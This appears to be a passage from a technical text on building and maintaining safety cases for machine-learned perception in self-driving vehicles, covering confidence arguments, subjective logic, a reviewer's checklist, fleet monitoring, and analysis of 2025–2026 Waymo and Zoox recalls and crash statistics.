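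Thomas and Conrad list further architectural measures for trains, including checks against maps, satellite positions and distance travelled. The positions of masts and signals along a route are known, so a train can slow down if it fails to detect one at the expected distance. This continuously tests the train's view ahead without any recordings of collisions, although recognising a mast doesn't show that the detector would recognise a fallen tree.

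Speed limits also help more on rails than on roads. If a freight train brakes at 0.6 m/s², it needs about 930 metres to stop from 120 km/h but only 100 metres from 40 km/h. At the lower speed, the detector doesn't have to recognise a person almost a kilometre away, and developers can test it with dummies on a short closed track.

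## Assembling the safety case and keeping it valid in service

A developer who has set the limits, run the tests and added safeguards still has to convince somebody else that the vehicle will stay within its safety target. The safety case puts the whole argument in one place. For a target of 10⁻⁷ injuries an hour, its outline could look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Reason to trust the evidence |
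|---|---|---|
| The vehicle causes at most 10⁻⁷ injuries an hour | The claims below, and similar ones for planning, brakes and computers | The shares and the residual add up to the target |
| Perception errors in each dangerous situation stay within their share | Hazard analysis, counts of how often the situation occurs | Simulated drives produced no crash outside the listed error sequences |
| The system loses an object for too long in at most a stated share of encounters | Recordings of whole encounters | Testers drew them at random from the operational profile |
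| The detector misses at most a stated share of frames | Labelled frames | Reviewers checked a sample of the labels, and the developers never saw the frames |
| A second sensor or a monitor catches a stated share of the misses | Tests of both together | The count includes misses with a shared cause |

The third column is a separate confidence argument. *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning* (Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues, 2019) identifies six points where a safety case for a learned component needs one. Two concern the whole vehicle: whether the assumptions about the operational design domain and the neighbouring components are valid, and whether the component's performance requirements are strict enough for the vehicle to meet its own. The other four concern the training process and choice of model, the training data, the test data, and the developer's conclusions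 from the test results.

They write the step from a test to a claim as an implication:

score on the test sample > target score ⇒ P(component meets its requirements) > required probability.

The left side is a fact about the test, and the developer has to justify inferring the right side from it. Burton and colleagues divide this justification into four claims: the sample can reveal the faults that matter, it represents the inputs in service, a better score means better actual performance, and the result extends to inputs with causes of failure that nobody has identified. Ordinary test sets provide weak support for all four. For example, they may share the biases of the training data.

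The paper's case study concerns partly hidden pedestrians. The researchers trained a small neural network on a public dataset of street images and looked for internal signals that respond to people's legs. In 383 test images, one signal responded to 85% of the pedestrians, but to only 18% after the researchers masked the lower half of each body. An average miss rate would not have revealed this dependence on legs. But the experiment measured internal signals, not misses, and in the paper's illustration the network still detects a woman whose legs are masked. A developer who finds such a dependence should then measure the miss rate for people behind parked cars and pushchairs.

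### Carrying uncertainty through the argument

Subjective logic is a method of calculating with incomplete evidence. It describes an opinion about a claim by three numbers that add up to 1: belief, disbelief and uncertainty. For r observations in favour and s against, the formulas in *Uncertainty Aware AI ML* (2018) give

belief = r / (r + s + 2), disbelief = s / (r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2).

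With no observations, the uncertainty is 1. To get a single probability, a base rate, usually 1/2, sets how much of the uncertainty counts in the claim's favour. The result is the same estimate that Herd and colleagues use for each driving situation in CUBICS.

The method also has rules for combining opinions. If two independent claims must both hold, and both have a base rate of 1/2, then

b = b₁b₂ + (b₁u₂ + u₁b₂) / 3,
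d = d₁ + d₂ − d₁d₂,
u = u₁u₂ + 2(b₁u₂ + u₁b₂) / 3.

Suppose a detector finds all 98 no-entry signs in a test. An auditor then picks 18 signs at random from the airports where the aircraft will taxi and finds that 16 are of a kind included in the test. The combined claim is that the next sign will be of a tested kind and that the detector will find it.

| Opinion | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
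|---|---|---|---|
| Detector finds signs of a tested kind (98 of 98) | 0.98 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Sign is of a tested kind (16 of 18) | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Both | 0.82 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Both, after finding 998 of 998 signs | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Both, after auditing 180 signs, with 160 of a tested kind | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

Ten times as much auditing cuts the uncertainty to a quarter, whereas the same increase in testing hardly reduces it. The larger audit also confirms the disbelief, showing that about one sign in nine is of a kind nobody has tested, a gap that the test score of 100% does not reveal.

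In *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, Herd and Burton apply the method to the usual metrics for learned models, because a single metric such as recall is only a partial and indirect measure of risk. In an example Fraunhofer published from this work, a measured recall of 98% falls to a cautious 96% after allowing for sample size, and to about 95% after also allowing for how well the model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. Burton, Herd and Zacchi (2024) use such opinions to judge whether a learned function meets its safety requirements, and with what confidence.

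At very low failure rates, the choice of base rate affects the estimate too much. After 20,000 approaches without a persistent miss, the uncertainty is about 10⁻⁴. The estimated miss probability is then 5 × 10⁻⁵ with a base rate of 1/2, but 10⁻⁶ with a base rate of 0.99, a fiftyfold improvement with no new evidence. The method also does not reduce the amount of testing needed. With a base rate of 1/2, the estimate drops below the pedestrian limit of 5 × 10⁻⁹ only after 200 million encounters, and an estimate is a weaker claim than an upper bound. The combination rule above also assumes independence, which fails if, for example, the same people chose the test signs and carried out the audit.

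### Confidence as a number or as answered doubts

The main reason for calculating confidence is that small doubts add up. A reviewer who is 99% sure of each of 20 independent claims is only 82% sure of all of them, and few people would notice this while reading a long document. A team can also use the numbers to decide where more evidence would be most useful, as in the sign example.

In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Bloomfield and Rushby instead want most steps of the argument to be deductive, like those in ISCaP. Everyone involved then searches systematically for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the argument. A defeater can rebut a claim ("the detector misses signs at dusk") or undercut the support for it ("all the recordings come from one airport"). The finished case records each defeater and its answer. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024)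 gives Bloomfield and Rushby's view that confidence cannot be reduced to a single measurement.

*How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) explains that their framework still allows subjective probabilities as a measure of how well the evidence supports the positive argument. Assessors then look for defeaters, and somebody has to explicitly accept any that remain.

Deductive steps only partly solve the problem of accumulating doubt. They remove doubt about the inferences, but doubts about the evidence still add up. If each of 20 pieces of evidence has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong can be as high as 20%. Critics of calculation object that it ignores whatever its author did not think of. Researchers who favour calculation have responded by building in defeaters, for example with subjective logic in a work listed by Herd and colleagues,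 but these cover only the doubts that somebody has raised.

Counting resolved doubts cannot replace either approach, because the count ignores how serious each doubt is and how thoroughly reviewers looked for them. One proposal expresses confidence as the number of resolved doubts, or defeaters, out of the total, for example 9 out of 10. If the unresolved defeater is that nobody has tested whether two sensors fail together, the joint miss rate could be a hundred times the claimed figure. A cursory review that raised only three easy doubts and resolved them would score 3 out of 3.

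Neither approach has much of a record in practice. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applies Assurance 2.0 to the most capable general-purpose AI systems, notes that at most two of 19 surveyed practitioners named it as a way of gaining confidence. According to the paper, the method should be useful for comparing parts of a case, even if it cannot give an absolute probability for the top claim.

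For perception, it makes sense to calculate the doubts for which there are counts, such as counts of frames, encounters or labels. Doubts without counts, such as whether the hazard analysis overlooked a situation, belong in the list of defeaters with a written answer. Multiplying both into a final "97% confident" would give guesses the same standing as measurements.

### A reviewer's checklist

| Question | Sign of trouble |
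|---|---|
| Do all the limits use the same harm and unit? | Crashes in one chapter and injuries in the next, with no conversion |
| Where does the residual come from? | A round figure with no source, or no figure |
| Where do the exposure and the share of harmful misses come from? | Two reports that define an encounter differently |
| Which tracker, brakes and speeds does the limit per frame assume? | Those of an earlier vehicle |
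| Did the testers count whole encounters? | Only a score per frame, and a formula for independent misses |
| Which condition contributes most to the upper bound? | One with fewer than 100 test frames |
| How did the testers choose the frames? | A public dataset, or no record |
| How many labels are wrong? | A target below the rate of label errors |
| How many versions of the model did they test on these data? | A report of the successful test only |
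| How does the simulated detector compare with the real one? | Matching averages, but no comparison of the longest runs of misses |
| Why should two channels fail independently? | Multiplied miss rates, and a remark that separate teams built them |
| What share of unfamiliar inputs does the monitor catch? | A percentage from inputs that the developers picked |
| Which software version produced each result? | Results older than the last update |
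| Which doubts remain? | An empty list |

A reviewer with little time should start with the questions about the residual, whole encounters and independent channels, because a mistake in any of these can outweigh all the other evidence. The developer may have a good answer to any question, but until the reviewer has seen it, the related claim has no support, whatever the rest of the document contains.

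### What to monitor in service

Under the UL 4600 standard, an argument is valid only if evidence supports every claim and that evidence rests on objective data. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) concludes that confidence must be updated while the system operates, because conditions change and the evidence is always finite.

Operators should monitor failures and also the safety case's assumptions, such as how often each kind of weather, road and encounter occurs. Signs of perception trouble include objects first detected at short range, tracks that vanish and reappear, and sensors that disagree. Hard braking, requests for remote help and traffic citations are signs of trouble in the vehicle as a whole. None of these reveals an object that no sensor detected, so people also have to label a random sample of the recordings.

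Data from service can change a result considerably. In the stopped-car example, Salay and colleagues assumed a stopped car every 500 metres, which led to a limit of one crash in 126 hours. If a year of driving showed a stopped car only every 2 kilometres, the exposure would be a quarter as high and the limit would be one crash in about 500 hours. The vehicle would meet the template limit of one crash in 450 hours for this one pattern. But the operator must not rely only on the vehicle's own detections for this count, because missed cars would lower the measured exposure and make the vehicle look safer. Hours without harm can also strengthen a justified prior belief through conservative Bayesian inference.

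The operator should decide in advance how many events would refute a claim. Suppose the safety case predicts one dangerously late detection per 10 million miles, and the fleet drives two million miles a week. If the prediction is correct, the operator can expect two such events in ten weeks, and the probability of six or more is less than 2%. Six is therefore a reasonable threshold for restricting operation and investigating. If the true rate is three times the predicted one, the fleet will reach this threshold within ten weeks in 55% of cases. A threshold of nine events in 20 weeks raises this to 84%, but the test takes twice as long.

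In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after a robotaxi operated by Waymo, an Alphabet company, passed a stopped school bus. Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week, so the agency thought it likely that similar incidents had happened before. A fleet of this size will meet unusual situations every week, but it accumulates hours too slowly to verify very low failure rates.

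### What to re-establish after a change

Retraining the detector, changing the software behind it and moving to a new city affect different claims:

| Claim | New detector | New tracker or planner | New city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Keep, unless the planner allows for the detector's weaknesses | Re-establish | Re-establish |
| Error sequences that cause a crash | Keep | Re-establish | Check for new situations |
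| Miss rate per frame | Re-establish | Keep, if the vehicle approaches objects as before | Re-establish |
| Objects lost for a whole encounter | Re-establish | Re-establish | Re-establish |
| Joint failures of two channels | Re-establish | Re-establish if the voting changes | Check for new shared causes |
| Share of misses that the monitor catches | Re-establish | Keep, but check the response to warnings | Re-establish |

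A change can also make an unchanged feature misbehave. Waymo's vehicles were already programmed to avoid blocking priority vehicles such as buses. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted, a software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the vehicles predicted other road users' intentions. Some vehicles that had stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights then classified themselves as blocking it or another priority vehicle, and drove on. Waymo traced the first known case to 22 September. By 17 November it had installed a fix in all 3,067 vehicles, and it knew of 12 citations and no collisions. A team that tested only the new predictions could have found them better on average and still missed this fault, so it also has to test every function that uses them.

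The fix may not have been enough. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 vehicles because most of the reported violations had happened after the fix, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. The NTSB, the independent US accident investigator, is examining incidents in Austin on 12 and 14 January, also after the fix. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but citations also depend on cameras and police, and few American school buses run during the summer break.

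### What the crash record of a large fleet can resolve

Waymo has compared its driverless vehicles with human drivers over more than 270 million miles, up to the end of June 2026, in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco. It counts crashes regardless of fault. The counts in the table follow from its published differences and percentages. The intervals treat the human rates as exact and use the Poisson distribution, which is standard for counts of rare events.

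| Outcome | Waymo | Expected at human rates | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | About 185 | About 1,030 | 82% | 79% to 84% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

The record is long enough to show a large reduction in both. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the comparison with human drivers. According to Waymo's safety page, the human rate for injury crashes includes a correction for the 32% that people do not report to the police. Without this correction, the reduction would be about 73%, which is outside the interval in the table. The rate for serious injuries has no such correction, but Waymo leaves out cases for which it could not get the police report in time. Two more serious crashes would lower the reduction from 95% to 91%.

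The driving record is too short to show whether the fleet causes fewer deaths than human drivers. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the US rate since 2014 at 1.1 to 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles, so human drivers would cause three or four deaths in 270 million miles. Even if none of the three serious crashes was fatal, the fleet has driven only about as far as Kalra and Paddock calculated it would need to show parity with human drivers. The national rate also includes freeways and country roads, while the human benchmark in Waymo's comparison excludes freeways.

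The reduction differs greatly between types of crash. Over 220.6 million miles up to March 2026, Waymo lists 13 injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, compared with the 340 that human drivers would have had. For front-to-rear crashes, which include those where another driver runs into the Waymo, it lists 73, compared with 139 for human drivers. These counts do not show how often perception errors caused the crashes.

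Insurance claims show a similar pattern. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a comparison over 25.3 million miles that found Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars. Similar figures for other companies are scarce because, as *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) notes, such rates can be calculated only for operators that publish their mileage.

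The comparison also shows roughly how strict safety-case targets are. At an average of 25 miles an hour, 270 million miles take 10.8 million hours, so the fleet had about 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ injury crashes an hour. That is 170 times the example target of 10⁻⁷ injuries an hour, although other people were presumably at fault in many of these crashes. A fleet can be much safer than human drivers and still provide no evidence that it meets such a target.

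### The 2026 recalls

When a US manufacturer finds a safety defect, it files a report with NHTSA, and this counts as a recall even if the remedy is a software update. The reports describe failures in service, so they can be compared with the claims a safety case would have made.

Zoox, a smaller robotaxi company, recalled the software on 105 vehicles in July 2026. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), on 20 June one of its empty vehicles encountered heavy smoke that hid the scene of a fire, which had no cones around it. The vehicle drove in, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. Zoox describes the defect as software that may not detect and respond to heavy smoke, which makes this mainly a perception failure. The incident is evidence against any claim that the developers had tested all the relevant conditions. Zoox found no other event of this kind,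 but one event is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate nearly five times the observed rate.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes Waymo's recall over flooded roads. On 20 April, an empty vehicle on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. The same day, Waymo narrowed the operational design domain for its whole fleet of 3,791 vehicles, using weather controls and changes to its maps. Driving on was a decision failure, but whether perception was also at fault depends on what the component had to report. If it only had to detect water, it met its requirement, and a better detector would not have helped. In an argument like ISCaP, which assumes that the rest of the vehicle works as designed, a resulting crash would then not count against the perception component. If the component also had to judge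 whether the road was passable, "potentially untraversable" was an incomplete answer, and part of the failure lies with perception.

The construction-zone recall, which covers 3,871 vehicles, involved both kinds of failure. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six events in Phoenix in April in which vehicles did not recognise ramp-closure signs and drove past them into freeway construction zones. On 18 May, seven vehicles in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo says the vehicles gave priority to avoiding other hazards, did not recognise the construction zone, or both. Its remedy addressed recognition and priorities, and made vehicles slow down when they might be in such a zone.

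| Recall | What the vehicle detected | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Zoox, smoke | Not the smoke | Perception |
| Waymo, flooded roads | The water | Decision |
| Waymo, school buses (2025) | The bus, for which it first stopped | Decision, after a change in prediction |
| Waymo, construction zones | The zone in some cases, perhaps, but not in others | Both |

An assessor outside the company can rarely go further than this. In all four reports, the field for the cause of the defect is blank, and none includes the number of smoky streets, floods, school buses or construction zones the vehicles handled correctly. Without those counts, nobody can calculate a failure rate from these events.

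Waymo resumed freeway driving on 25 June with the new software. Its vehicles were involved in eight more incidents with closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November, according to the new recall documents cited in Rivers (2026), *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. California barred the vehicles from its freeways, and Waymo stopped freeway driving nationwide. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these events and was still working on a remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The crash comparison uses a benchmark for surface streets, so it provides no evidence either way about this hazard.

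The second November recall followed a collision at an intersection where police were directing traffic. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, the vehicle stopped at an officer's signal, then moved off after passing traffic blocked its view of the officer. Detecting no officer in those frames was correct. The vehicle needed to retain the instruction while the officer was hidden, and tests on single frames cannot check whether it does.

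The return of the closed-lane incidents shows how much evidence a remedy needs. The 13 events in the July report fell within 38 days, or about 2.4 a week. To show with 95% confidence that new software has cut this rate to a tenth, the fleet would have to drive on freeways for about 12 weeks without an event. But the 13 events happened on only three days, so several vehicles probably failed for the same reason. If each of those days counts as one event, the same demonstration would take about a year. Both durations are rough because Waymo restricted freeway driving for part of the 38 days. Even if no vehicle had entered a closed lane in the 14 weeks between the restart and 1 October, Waymo could have claimed a tenfold improvement only by treating every vehicle's failure as independent.
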